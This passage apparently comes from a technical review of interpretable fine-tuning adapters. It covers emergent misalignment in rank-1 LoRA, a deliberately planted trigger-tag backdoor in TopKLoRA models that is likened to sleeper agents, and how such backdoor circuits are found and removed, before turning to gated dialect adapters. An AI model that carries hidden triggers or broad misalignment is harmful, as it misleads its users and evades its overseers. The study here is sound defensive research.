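
To find out, they sorted the medical fine-tune's answers into four groups: aligned medical, misaligned medical, aligned non-medical and misaligned non-medical. They then used logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of inputs that best separates two groups, to tell each pair of groups apart from the nine latent values alone. Accuracy was above 60 per cent for every pair and highest, at 69 per cent, for misaligned against aligned medical answers. Guessing would have given 50 per cent if the groups were of equal size, so the latents carried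 some information about topic and alignment, but not much.

Soligo and colleagues refitted the regressions on the tokens that most affected the difference between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the chat model's. Only two latents had regression weights clearly different from zero in the regression separating medical from non-medical misaligned answers. Six had substantial weights in the regression separating misaligned from aligned answers on non-medical subjects. They concluded that two adapters contributed to narrowly medical misalignment and six to general misalignment.

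The regressions alone can't support that conclusion. Two latents that only responded to medical vocabulary would also separate medical from non-medical answers, whatever their write directions did. Regression weights can also mislead when two inputs carry the same information, because one may receive almost all the weight. The more important evidence comes from Soligo and colleagues steering the model with subsets of the adapters. They report that the write directions contained a distinct representation of medical misalignment, which wouldn't be there if the latents only detected the topic. These results come from one model trained on one dataset, so the split between two and six may not recur.

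It does suggest that fine-tuning taught the model both a narrow behaviour and a broad one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, later showed that a model can learn the narrow task without the broad misalignment if training also penalises changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without that penalty, training favours the general solution because it is more stable and more efficient. The nine-adapter model could represent the two behaviours separately, but a model with one latent must use the same direction for anything narrow and anything general that it learns. The restriction therefore affects what an interpreter can find here, even though the two models behave alike.

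### The rotation during training

A rank-1 adapter is also easy to track during training, because its write direction is a single vector that one can save at every step. Turner and colleagues did this and reported a phase transition in which the write vector rotated abruptly over a short stretch of training. They linked this rotation to the onset of emergent misalignment. If the link were reliable, a developer could detect the misalignment during fine-tuning by watching for the rotation, without asking the model any questions.

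Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, measure how sharply the write vector turns during training. They take the vector at a given step, five steps earlier and five steps later. They then subtract the middle vector from the other two and compute the cosine similarity of the two differences. For example, if the vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and continues to (2, 0), the differences are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the similarity is −1. If it turns to (1, 1) instead, the second difference is (0, 1) and the similarity rises to 0. If it goes back to (0, 0), the similarity is +1. A sudden peak in similarity therefore marks a sharp turn.

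This calculation doesn't measure harm, and the write vector could turn during training on almost any dataset. The vector starts at zero and first moves in whatever direction reduces the training error fastest, perhaps towards the typical length and tone of the answers. Once the adapter has learned that, reducing the remaining error may require moving in another direction.

The obvious control is to train the same kind of adapter on harmless data and look for the same rotation. According to Masiak and colleagues, Isayama and colleagues found the rotation with benign training data in *Emergent misalignment as a distributional phase transition in rank-1 LoRA fine-tuning* (2026). Masiak and colleagues conclude that a rank-1 adapter's training dynamics are not diagnostic. If the rotation also appears in harmless runs, it can't identify harmful ones unless its size or timing differs between them.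 The rotation might still mark the moment when an adapter settles on what it will learn, but finding out what it learned would require testing the model.

Rao and colleagues' own experiment supports the same conclusion. They wrote safe answers to match the risky financial advice, giving them 6,000 questions with both a risky and a safe answer. They trained a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B in three phases (risky, safe, then risky again) and repeated the experiment with the risky and safe phases swapped. In the first risky phase, the measure spiked near step 200, but they found no correlation between the spike and the misalignment scores. The second risky phase had no comparable spike. Every later phase, including the safe one, had several peaks and troughs that grew larger as training went on.

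This is weaker evidence than a clean benign control would provide. The safe phase began with an adapter that had already learned risky advice, so some of its turns may come from unlearning. Rao and colleagues also compare the spike in the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, which makes the timing comparison less reliable. Still, the spike did not recur when the risky data returned, which would be unlikely if it were a dependable signature of misalignment.

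### Several functions on one direction

Rao and colleagues also came across a confound that bears on what a single direction contains. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and later training on risky advice failed to misalign it again. Then they noticed the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model, which suggests the apparent protection was largely an effect of answer length.

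An adapter with one latent cannot control different effects separately. Suppose its write vector is b = m + l, where m pushes towards harmful advice and l towards short, confident answers. A latent value of 2 adds 2m + 2l, so no input can add one part without the other, and setting the latent to zero removes both. The line along which b lies is identifiable, but its division into meaningful parts is not. This is why Masiak and colleagues' warning about single directions matters in practice.

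There is some evidence that the rank-1 adapters change more than the harmfulness of the model's answers. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) studies chat models' bias towards harmless tasks when they predict coin-flip-like choices in the user's part of a conversation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rank-1 sports and financial adapters removed about half of this bias, and the rank-32 versions removed far more, although the harmful training data contained nothing resembling these choices. This might reflect a second function mixed into the same direction, or a single preference for harm that also appears in this setting. Raising the rank does not always strengthen an adapter's effects, however. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that broad misalignment from training on insecure code falls almost to zero as rank rises.

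Editing the write vector could help distinguish these possibilities. Soligo and colleagues have already removed the persona direction from it and measured how far misalignment fell. Repeating the edit while also measuring answer length and the coin-flip bias would show whether all three change together. If misalignment fell but the other two did not change, the single direction would contain at least two separable parts.

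## Sparse adapter activations and a planted backdoor

A rank-1 adapter that has learned both harmful advice and short answers on its one direction cannot separate them. TopKLoRA has dozens of latents per matrix and uses only a few of them on each token, so it has room to separate such effects. Masiak and a partly different team presented a first version at a 2025 workshop and treated its latents much like SAE features. In the 2026 version, Masiak and colleagues added a ReLU and set the more practical goal of finding the latents behind one learned behaviour and switching them off.

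### One token through the adapter

In symbols, the adapter computes z = ReLU(Ax), keeps the k largest entries and multiplies by B:

output = (α/r) B TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax))

In this example, an adapter has four latents and k = 2, and the activation at some token is x = (2, 1). We leave out the constant.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read direction | (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
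| Reading, Ax | 3 | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| After the ReLU | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| After keeping the top two | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Write direction | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The output is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). An ordinary LoRA with the same A and B would use all four readings, including the −4, and output (0, 7).

The adapter activates at most k latents per token. On a second token with x = (−4, 3), the readings are −1, −2, 3 and −4, so only latent 3 is nonzero after the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the adapter would also have selected latent 1, which has the second-largest reading (−1), and subtracted its write direction.

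Because the selection changes from token to token, an engineer cannot add the finished update to W₀ and run an ordinary model, as one can with ordinary LoRA. The selection is also easy to lose by accident. According to interpretable-finetuning's *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, a model card for fifteen of the Gemma adapters, a standard software library loads the adapters without any error but runs them as ordinary LoRA, so the resulting model is different.

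### What the ReLU and the selection each fix

If the latents are mixed, B cannot undo the mixing, because the ReLU first sets negative values to 0. Suppose we replace latent 1 in the example with the sum of latents 1 and 2. Its value becomes 3 − 4 = −1, the ReLU turns that into 0, and no change to B can recover the original 3. For the same reason, B cannot undo a flip of a latent's sign.

With the ReLU alone, each latent could still have its own positive scale. Multiplying latent 3's read direction by four and dividing its write direction by four would leave its contribution unchanged. The top-k selection removes this freedom too, because it compares latents with one another. After the rescaling, latent 3 has a reading of 4 and displaces latent 4 from the top two, so the output changes from (3, 2) to (4, 1). Only scaling all the latents by the same factor leaves the selection unchanged. Even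 so, a second training run with a different random seed can learn different latents.

Selection makes training harder, though. Gradients tell the training process how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A small change to an unselected latent normally has no effect at all, so its gradient is zero, and a latent that never gets selected would never learn. Masiak and colleagues get around this with a straight-through estimator, which uses one rule to compute the output and a smoother one to compute gradients. They multiply the latents by a gate

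g = m + m̃ − stopgrad(m̃), where m̃ = k softmax(z/τ)

Here m is 1 for selected latents and 0 for the others, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. The softmax turns the latents into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for larger latents. Stopgrad makes the training software treat its contents as a constant, so the last two terms cancel in the output, but only the stopgrad term disappears from the gradient. In the example, m is (1, 0, 0, 1) and m̃ is about (1.29, 0.06, 0.17, 0.47). Latent 3 adds nothing to the output, but training can still adjust its read direction. Training can't do this for latent 2 on this token, because its reading is negative and the ReLU blocks the gradient.

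The estimator mattered little. Masiak and colleagues retrained a one-layer adapter on Gemma-2-2B with and without it, using two seeds. Across the two seeds, 7 and 4 of the 448 latents went unused with the estimator, compared with 5 and 2 without it.

They say they trained the adapters on the task loss alone (the error in predicting the next token), with no penalty for using many latents, and for this reason they expect the latents to be causal. However, the model card lists small penalties for decorrelation, orthogonality and usage. Its fifteen adapters have the same rank, k, seeds and training data as the ones in the paper. If they are the same adapters, these penalties may have helped to keep the latents distinct.

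### Latents as conditional steering vectors

Masiak and colleagues interpret each latent as a conditional steering vector, with the read direction as the condition and the write direction as the vector.

Latents on the attention output and the MLP's down-projection write their vectors directly into the residual stream. Latents on the other five matrices change queries, keys, values or the MLP's inner units, and affect the residual stream only through the frozen computation that follows. Every latent also changes the input to latents in later layers. A learned behaviour may therefore depend on many latents acting together, which is why Masiak and colleagues look for circuits.

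The condition for a behaviour may not be found in a read direction, although the phrase "conditional steering vector" suggests that it is. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on several tasks with rank-64 adapters. They found that a single-layer adapter often added nearly the same direction to every token they examined, whether or not the token was related to the task. They also tested a backdoor task, in which the model had to choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. For this task, they trained a fixed vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The model still behaved conditionally, with close to 100 per cent accuracy on new prompts of the same kind.

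Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, and that only triggered prompts contain a match for the changed queries. When they restored the base model's queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. If this explanation is right, the backdoor's condition is in the frozen model, not in the learned vector.

A TopKLoRA latent could work the same way. It might be essential to a backdoor yet equally active on harmless prompts. A label based on the text that activates it would then not include the trigger.

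### The backdoor and the search for its circuit

To test their method, Masiak and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in three models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model on 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, plus copies of 500 of them with a different tag at the start of the prompt and a fixed hostile phrase as the answer. The backdoor is a harmless version of the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. The trained models gave the fixed response to at least 94 per cent of new prompts with the trigger tag and to at most 0.5 per cent of those with the ordinary tag. Some adapters covered the seven matrices of one layer, some nine neighbouring layers, and some the whole model. They trained each arrangement with five different random seeds.

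The search method, contrastive latent circuit discovery, compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. It starts from the model's preference for the backdoor response over the normal one:

μ(x) = log p(backdoor response | x) − log p(normal response | x)

For each pair, the method records the latents on both prompts, moves them gradually from their ordinary values to their triggered values, and averages the gradient of μ along the way. A latent's score is its change in value multiplied by this average gradient. If a latent rises from 0 to 3, and each unit adds 0.5 to μ on average, it scores 1.5. The method adds up the scores over all tokens and averages the totals over 64 pairs.

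A latent that is equally active on both prompts scores zero here, even if it is essential. Wang and colleagues' result makes this case plausible. Masiak and colleagues also describe scoring against a switched-off adapter, which would detect such a latent.

The scores are only estimates, so the next stage tests the latents by switching them off. It starts with the 2,500 highest-scoring latents, or all of them if the adapter has fewer, and works up from the lowest-scoring. It removes a latent permanently if the remaining ones still pass both the necessity test and the sufficiency test on 80 prompts. This produces a new ranking, with the kept latents ahead of the removed ones. The final stage tests progressively larger sets of latents from the top of this ranking, and the first set to pass both tests on 1,000 fresh prompts is the verified circuit.

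The verified circuit's size is an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. The final stage tries only preset sizes, and on one-layer Gemma adapters it went from 300 latents straight to 400. The size also depends on how the latents are ranked. In an earlier comparison, one of these adapters had a verified circuit of 20 latents when the elimination stage set the ranking, but needed 150 or 200 when the ranking used scores alone. Removing latents one at a time can also miss a smaller circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three components, in which removing any one breaks the circuit but removing a particular two together leaves a single component that works on its own.

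### Circuit sizes against ordinary LoRA

For comparison, Masiak and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank on the same data and matrices, and applied the same tests. The table gives the median size of the verified circuit on Gemma-2-2B.

| Layers with adapters | Latents in the adapter | Circuit in ordinary LoRA | Circuit in TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 448 | 400 (89.3%) | 100 (22.3%) |
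| Nine | 4,032 | 2,800 (69.4%) | 300 (7.4%) |
| All 26 | 11,648 | 4,800 (41.2%) | 400 (3.4%) |

The TopKLoRA circuit was smaller in all 30 matched pairs across Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. But 100 to 400 latents is still a lot for a person to read, especially for a behaviour as simple as repeating one phrase.

Two further measurements show how cleanly the circuit separates from everything else the adapter learned. One is a control in which the researchers removed the same number of latents at random and checked whether the backdoor still worked. The other is retention, the share of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following that is left once the circuit is gone. A language model, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and

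retention = (score without the circuit − base model's score) / (intact score − base model's score)

so 1 means no loss and 0 means a return to the base model. These are again medians for Gemma-2-2B.

| Layers with adapters | Backdoor rate after random removal, LoRA | Same, TopKLoRA | Retention, LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Nine | 0% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
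| All 26 | 80% | 100% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The random control puts ordinary LoRA at a disadvantage, because removing a random 89 per cent of almost any adapter would destroy what it does. Ordinary LoRA's failure on this control therefore mostly reflects the large size of its circuits. A fairer comparison would leave out sufficiency and measure only how many of the top-ranked latents must be removed to stop the backdoor. The gap is still wide on that measure. TopKLoRA adapters needed at most the top 1.2 to 6.8 per cent of their latents removed, depending on the model and placement, and ordinary LoRA 20.6 to 38.9 per cent.

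Sparsity made the biggest practical difference when nine layers had adapters. Removing the circuit destroyed most of the instruction-following in an ordinary LoRA but almost none in a TopKLoRA. Masiak and colleagues also trained clean twins, which had the same seeds and instructions but no poisoned examples. After the removal, the nine-layer TopKLoRA models scored 3.06 on average, against 3.14 for their twins. With adapters in every layer, ordinary LoRA kept its instruction-following just as well as TopKLoRA, even though the procedure removed 41 per cent of the adapter. A developer who knew the trigger and only wanted to remove the backdoor from such a model would not have needed a sparse adapter.

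With a single layer, the method mostly failed. On Gemma-2-2B, median retention was 0.12, with a range of 0.00 to 0.93 across seeds. The average score after removal was 1.66, compared with 2.76 for the clean twins. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the circuit took up 68 per cent of the TopKLoRA adapter, and removing random latents usually stopped the backdoor as well. Qwen2.5-7B kept its instruction-following in all five one-layer versions, but there was no ordinary LoRA to compare it with.

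A shortage of latents doesn't explain the weak results. In separate runs on Gemma-2-2B, a one-layer adapter with 1,792 latents had a median retention of 0.45, while a nine-layer adapter with 2,016 had 0.94. Perhaps the two behaviours have to share latents when the adapter is confined to one layer.

The removal was thorough in every model. On 4,000 further triggered prompts each, none produced the hostile phrase more than three times. The backdoor may not have caused all of these outputs, since one prompt asked for a humorous ending to a complaint about hating chores. The researchers did not save the answers, so this can't be checked.

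### A circuit planted in advance

A circuit that passes both tests can produce the backdoor, and the backdoor stops without it, but the search may still have missed the latents that learned the backdoor. Masiak and colleagues checked for this by choosing beforehand where the backdoor would go.

They used gradient routing, a method introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) that restricts which parts of a network chosen training examples can update. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small language model so that training on the word "California" could update the middle layers only through a single coordinate of the residual stream. That coordinate also came to represent related words, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", and increasing it made the model write about California.

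Masiak and colleagues followed a later variant from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which blocks updates to the weights. The original version blocks the gradients flowing back through activations. This disturbs the rest of training more and, according to Shilov and colleagues, lets more of the routed knowledge leak into other weights.

In nine-layer Gemma adapters, examples with the trigger could update only the planted set, which is the first d latents on each of the 63 matrices. Ordinary examples updated every latent. The researchers trained twelve such models, and the search found a verified circuit in eleven.

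| Planted latents per matrix | Planted latents in total | Share of the circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance | Models in which the whole planted set was sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 98% | 12.5% | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 252 | 80% | 6.2% | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 126 | 39% | 3.1% | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 63 | 42% | 1.6% | 0 of 2 |

Switching off the planted set stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts in every model, which shows that the routing worked. The search also worked, in that the circuits it found overlapped the planted set far more than chance would predict. In models trained without routing, the overlap with the same 504 positions was 11 per cent, about what chance gives, so the search is not inherently biased towards those positions.

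But with one or two planted latents per matrix, more than half of the typical verified circuit lay outside the planted set. No triggered example had ever updated the latents outside that set, so they didn't learn the backdoor response, though they can help produce it when the rest of the adapter is off. Membership in a verified circuit is therefore weaker evidence of what a latent learned than it first appears.

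The last column is odder because keeping only the planted set preserved the backdoor in just 2 of 11 models, though this should work if the backdoor is inside that set. Masiak and colleagues found the reason by adding planted latents back in order of rank. The backdoor returned almost completely with the first 10 to 30, then weakened as they added more. Some planted latents suppress the behaviour when the rest of the adapter is missing. This is possible because ordinary examples had also trained the planted latents, alongside all the others. In Shilov and colleagues' own recipe, some ordinary examples run with the dedicated parameters switched off, which trains the rest of the network to work without them.

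All eleven models had a verified circuit made entirely of planted latents, as well as the mixed ones the unrestricted search had found, so several different circuits can each work. In a second experiment that supports this, Masiak and colleagues repeated the elimination stage on the one-layer Gemma adapters, visiting the latents in random order. The resulting circuits still passed but were larger, with a median of 61 per cent of the adapter instead of 22. The sets of latents that survived elimination under different orders had only 7 to 23 per cent of their members in common, including a shared core of three to nine latents.

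This kind of redundancy also occurs outside adapters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify which of two named people is receiving something, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. The search produced two circuits of roughly 1,200 connections each, with an overlap of 4.1 per cent, and both always chose the right name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using groups of words that differed in frequency. Connections found with one group also helped with the others, and the researchers found no reliable sign that the underlying computation differed, although the circuits looked specialised. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. For TopKLoRA, that would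 mean paying more attention to the shared core than to any one verified circuit.

### Is the backdoor really more spread out in ordinary LoRA?

The comparison with ordinary LoRA is flawed because the latents of an ordinary LoRA are not identifiable. The same adapter can be written with different latents, so the size of a circuit depends on which version is counted. If a backdoor depends on the sum of all 64 latents on a matrix, its circuit there includes all 64. Rewriting the adapter so that its first latent is that sum reduces the circuit to one latent. The figure of 69.4 per cent for nine layers describes the version that training happened to produce, and another version of the same adapter might have a much smaller circuit.

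Some evidence suggests that it would. In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary adapters on 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, mostly for mathematics. They replaced the write directions on each matrix with perpendicular ones covering the same space, kept only the most important few, and continued training. Accuracy was best with two or four directions per matrix, and no case needed eight. In a stricter test on the Qwen model, they ranked directions across the whole adapter. On a set of school mathematics problems, the top 32 directions scored 55 per cent, 32 random directions scored 32 per cent, and the full adapter scored 61 per cent.

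These results suggest that raw latents make an ordinary LoRA look more diffuse than it is. They don't show how much of the gap in circuit size this explains, because continued training after the cut could let the remaining directions take over lost functions, and solving mathematics problems is a different task from repeating a phrase. Sato and colleagues also got mixed results when they rotated their directions, and conclude that the concentration is real but not tied to a particular set of axes.

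In one set of runs, Masiak and colleagues varied k while keeping 64 latents per matrix. At k = 64 the selection has no effect, so the adapter is an ordinary LoRA with a ReLU. With nine layers, two of three such adapters had verified circuits, with a median size of 13.7 per cent. At k = 8 the median was 5.0 per cent. If these numbers are comparable with the 69.4 per cent for ordinary LoRA, which comes from a later set-up, the ReLU alone accounts for most of the reduction, and limiting each token to eight latents adds a smaller part. The benefit might then come largely from having well-defined latents at all. However, none of the three ReLU-only adapters with one layer had a verified circuit, and retention with nine layers was only 0.73, so the selection seems to help separate the backdoor from the rest.

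To test whether sparse training creates this structure or exposes one that ordinary LoRA also has, one could take the trained ordinary adapters, rewrite the latents on each matrix so that the first lies along the average difference between prompts with and without the trigger, and run the same search again. Circuits that shrank to a few per cent would indicate that ordinary LoRA has the structure too, while circuits that stayed large would indicate that sparse training created it.

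The second outcome would not be surprising, because restrictions of this kind can change how a model works. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes further training models with up to 7 billion parameters under a penalty on attention connections. The models predicted text as well as before with less than 0.5 per cent of the connections left. The extra training produced these simpler circuits, so they are a poor guide to how the models worked before. Similarly, a small backdoor circuit in a TopKLoRA adapter may have no counterpart in a dense update trained on the same poisoned data.

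Results are less clear-cut for backdoors in unrestricted models. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger phrase. They trained SAEs on the finished models and searched for features that respond to the trigger. Some features in the attention and MLP layers identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing features from the residual stream was more effective. At one layer of the larger model, it lowered the rate of switching to French by 38 percentage points, or by 79 if the SAE's training text had included extra triggered examples. For German, the reduction was only 2 points with the ordinary training text, although the best feature detected the trigger just as well as its French counterpart.

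Earlier work on the same models found that the triggers use language components the model already has. Those components would stay in the frozen base model, where Masiak and colleagues hardly looked, which makes the two approaches hard to compare. Antoun and colleagues also had to discard cases in which the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of the activations suppressed the backdoor by itself. Switching off the whole adapter is certain to remove the backdoor, so the search can only show how little of it needs to be switched off.

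### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The method can't yet handle the case that motivates the work, a poisoned dataset of unknown origin. Every stage of the search, from the paired prompts to the final count of backdoor responses, requires knowing both the trigger and the response, and someone who fine-tunes on such data knows neither. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a fixed tag is an easy kind of trigger. A backdoor triggered by a topic or a date might involve more latents and overlap more with ordinary behaviour.

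If the latents were readable, an auditor could search the adapter for one with a suspicious condition or effect, without having to guess the trigger first. The 2025 version included some automatic labelling of latents, but Masiak and colleagues did not interpret individual latents in the 2026 study, so there is no evidence yet that a person or a language model could find the backdoor this way. Researchers could test this with the existing poisoned adapters and their clean counterparts, whose training data differ in only 500 examples. They could give an auditor descriptions of the latents in both, without revealing the trigger, and ask which adapter is poisoned.

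## Gated and orthogonal adapters

A TopKLoRA latent has an effect only if it is among the largest on its matrix, so its value decides both whether it acts and how strongly. A gated adapter separates these two roles. It multiplies each latent's contribution by a second number, the gate, which also depends on the input. With latents zᵢ, write directions bᵢ and gates gᵢ, and leaving out the usual constant, the output is

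g₁z₁b₁ + g₂z₂b₂ + … + gᵣzᵣbᵣ

Each term comes from one rank-1 piece of the update. If every gate is 1, the adapter is an ordinary LoRA. TopKLoRA's selection is a hard gate, meaning it is always 0 or 1. Gates could help with interpretation because they show when each piece is in use, which may be easier to understand than what the piece does.

### Gates that read a location

The gates in GLoRIA, the Dutch speech adapter, depend only on a recording's latitude and longitude. Mehralian and colleagues trained it on a 411-hour corpus of spontaneous dialect speech from Belgium, the southern Netherlands and French Flanders. Most of the speakers had spent nearly all their lives in one village, so the interview location is a good guide to their dialect. A separate small network for each adapted matrix computes up to 128 gates. The network's last step, log(1 + eᵘ), makes every gate positive, so a location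 can add a piece but not subtract one.

The orthonormality penalty, which pushes the read and write directions to be perpendicular and of length 1, is

‖BᵀB − I‖² + ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

Fixing the length of each write direction makes the sizes of different gates comparable. Without this constraint, halving a gate everywhere and doubling its write direction would leave the adapter's output unchanged.

The entropy penalty converts the gates at each location into shares pᵢ, which add up to 1, and computes

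−(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ) / log r

With four pieces, the penalty is 1 if all the gates are equal, 0.5 if two are equal and the others are zero, and 0 if only one is nonzero. But an adapter that used the same single piece in every village would also score 0, so any tendency for different villages to use different pieces has to come from the speech data.

The table compares word error rates, roughly the percentage of words that a model gets wrong. Each figure is an average over dialect regions.

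| Model | Uses coordinates | Five regions in training | Four regions not in training | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recogniser | No | 64.3 | 61.3 | 63.0 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | No | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | No | 33.8 | 39.8 | 36.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 32.2 | 40.0 | 35.7 |
| GLoRIA, rank 128 | Yes | 31.0 | 39.1 | 34.6 |

GLoRIA beats LoRA by nearly six points, but LoRA never receives the coordinates, so the gap reflects both gating and the extra information. The better comparison is with the fully fine-tuned model that does receive them. GLoRIA beats that model by about one point, even though it trains only a tenth of the parameters.

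Mehralian and colleagues fine-tuned the recogniser on dialect speech for five epochs without coordinates before adding the adapter. The ordinary weights therefore probably hold much of what the dialects have in common, and the gates mainly reflect how the dialects differ.

### What the dialect maps show

The adapter has 128 gates on each of 48 matrices, which gives 6,144 gates for every location. Mehralian and colleagues recorded them at 488 locations and reduced the results to 16 patterns with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of positive numbers as a sum of a few patterns. Like Ward and colleagues, they needed this second decomposition to make their adapter readable. On a map, four of the patterns were strongest in French Flanders, Limburg, East Flanders and the area around Antwerp, although the adapter had never received dialect labels.

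The patches on these maps are less surprising than they look, because the gates take only coordinates as input. Neighbouring regions would tend to have similar gates even if the network had learned nothing about speech. It matters more whether the edges of the patches fall where the dialects change. Antwerp is the best evidence that they do, because linguists already recognised its speech as distinct within the larger Brabant region.

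Limburg is the weakest case because the training data contained no recordings from that region, so the gate values there are extrapolated from other places. Mehralian and colleagues interpret the high values in Limburg to mean that its dialect is further from standard Dutch than East Flemish is. The values could also be high because Limburg lies outside the area the network trained on. Limburg is also the only region where GLoRIA did worse than full fine-tuning without coordinates, with an error rate of 49.4 per cent against 48.4.

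This evidence is only correlational. Mehralian and colleagues did not switch off any pattern to see on which recordings errors increased. The experiment would be easy, because researchers can overwrite the gates or enter false coordinates. If the Antwerp pattern handles Antwerp speech, removing it should increase errors on Antwerp recordings more than on others.

### Perpendicular directions can still rotate

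The earlier 45-degree example, in which a rotation left both the orthonormality penalty and the output unchanged, is one case of a general rule. Suppose the penalty is exactly zero, so BᵀB = I and AAᵀ = I, and leave out the gates for now. Let M be any rotation, which means that its inverse is its transpose Mᵀ. Replace B with BMᵀ and A with MA. Then

(BMᵀ)ᵀ(BMᵀ) = M(BᵀB)Mᵀ = MMᵀ = I

(MA)(MA)ᵀ = M(AAᵀ)Mᵀ = MMᵀ = I

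(BMᵀ)(MA) = BA

The penalty does at least narrow the ways to rewrite the adapter. An unrestricted r-by-r matrix M has r² free parameters, while a rotation has r(r − 1)/2. For a rank-128 adapter, the count falls from 16,384 to 8,128, which still leaves many ways to rewrite it.

Requiring unit length removes information that could help identify the pieces. If the pieces were perpendicular but had different strengths, an interpreter could find them from BA alone, because only one set of perpendicular axes would be stretched by those different amounts. When every piece has strength 1, the axes are all stretched equally, so BA alone doesn't show which set is the right one.

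Gates bring the differences back. Write G for the diagonal matrix with the gates along its diagonal, so that the update is BGA. Rotating the directions as before gives

BGA = (BMᵀ)(MGMᵀ)(MA)

This is also a gated adapter only if MGMᵀ is diagonal. With two pieces and a 45-degree rotation, the off-diagonal entries are (g₂ − g₁)/2, so the two gates must be equal. For example, if A and B are both the identity matrix, x = (1, 2) and the gates are (1, 0), the original adapter outputs (1, 0), but an adapter with rotated directions and the same gates outputs (1.5, 1.5).

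When the gates vary between locations, the directions can be determined even if they are not perpendicular. Suppose the directions are linearly independent and the gates are gᵢ at one location and hᵢ at another, all nonzero. Undoing the second location's update and then applying the first's multiplies each write direction bᵢ by gᵢ/hᵢ. If these ratios all differ, the resulting matrix determines the directions up to their length. If two gates stay in exact proportion across all locations, their ratios are always equal and their two pieces can still be mixed freely.

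This could affect GLoRIA. Sixteen patterns were enough to summarise its 6,144 gates, so many of the 128 gates on a given matrix may follow nearly the same map. The data would then determine a group of pieces much better than each piece in it, which is a good reason to interpret the patterns rather than the pieces.

Orthogonal fine-tuning is a different method with a similar name. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ with RW₀, where R is a trained rotation. This preserves the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them. The change (R − I)W₀ need not have low rank, so the method does not supply a short list of latents to interpret. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made it faster and reduced its memory use in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*.

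### Freezing a learned set of directions

Sato and colleagues' method, Learned-Basis LoRA, switches to perpendicular write directions partway through training. For each weight matrix, the new directions have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of B. Sato and colleagues store these directions in U and set C = UᵀB, so B = UC and the update BA equals UCA. They then freeze U and continue to train C and A, so the adapter can still change what it writes, but only within the space that B's columns spanned at the switch.

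Freezing the space later improved the Qwen model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 31 per cent of them when the space was frozen after 100 steps and training continued for 300 more, and 53 per cent when it was frozen after 300 steps and training continued for 100 more.

They checked the conversion in 14 training runs. Accuracy was the same immediately before and after it, and the rebuilt write matrices differed from the originals by at most 0.25 per cent. This confirms that the conversion loses nothing, but it doesn't show that the columns of U are meaningful. C can absorb any rotation of those columns, so any other perpendicular basis for the same space would have passed the check. This may also explain why their experiments with rotated directions gave mixed results.

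The evidence for the learned space itself is stronger. Sato and colleagues took a fully trained adapter for Qwen, kept only the part of each write matrix that lay in that space, and tested the model on GSM8K without further training. This part accounted for 95.9 per cent of the update's squared size. With it alone, the model scored 53 per cent, compared with 61 for the whole adapter and 32 for the base model. With only the remaining 4 per cent of the update, the model scored 29 per cent, no improvement over the base model, yet removing that remainder from the whole adapter lost more than a quarter of the gain. On Llama, removing a similar amount lowered the score by only one point.

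A second comparison continued training from one partly trained Qwen adapter. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 57 per cent in the learned space and 32 per cent in a random space. Sato and colleagues conclude that the choice of space has a causal effect. This comparison is harder to interpret because the two runs don't start from equally good models. A random space contains less than 1 per cent of a trained update, so switching to it throws away almost everything the adapter has learned.

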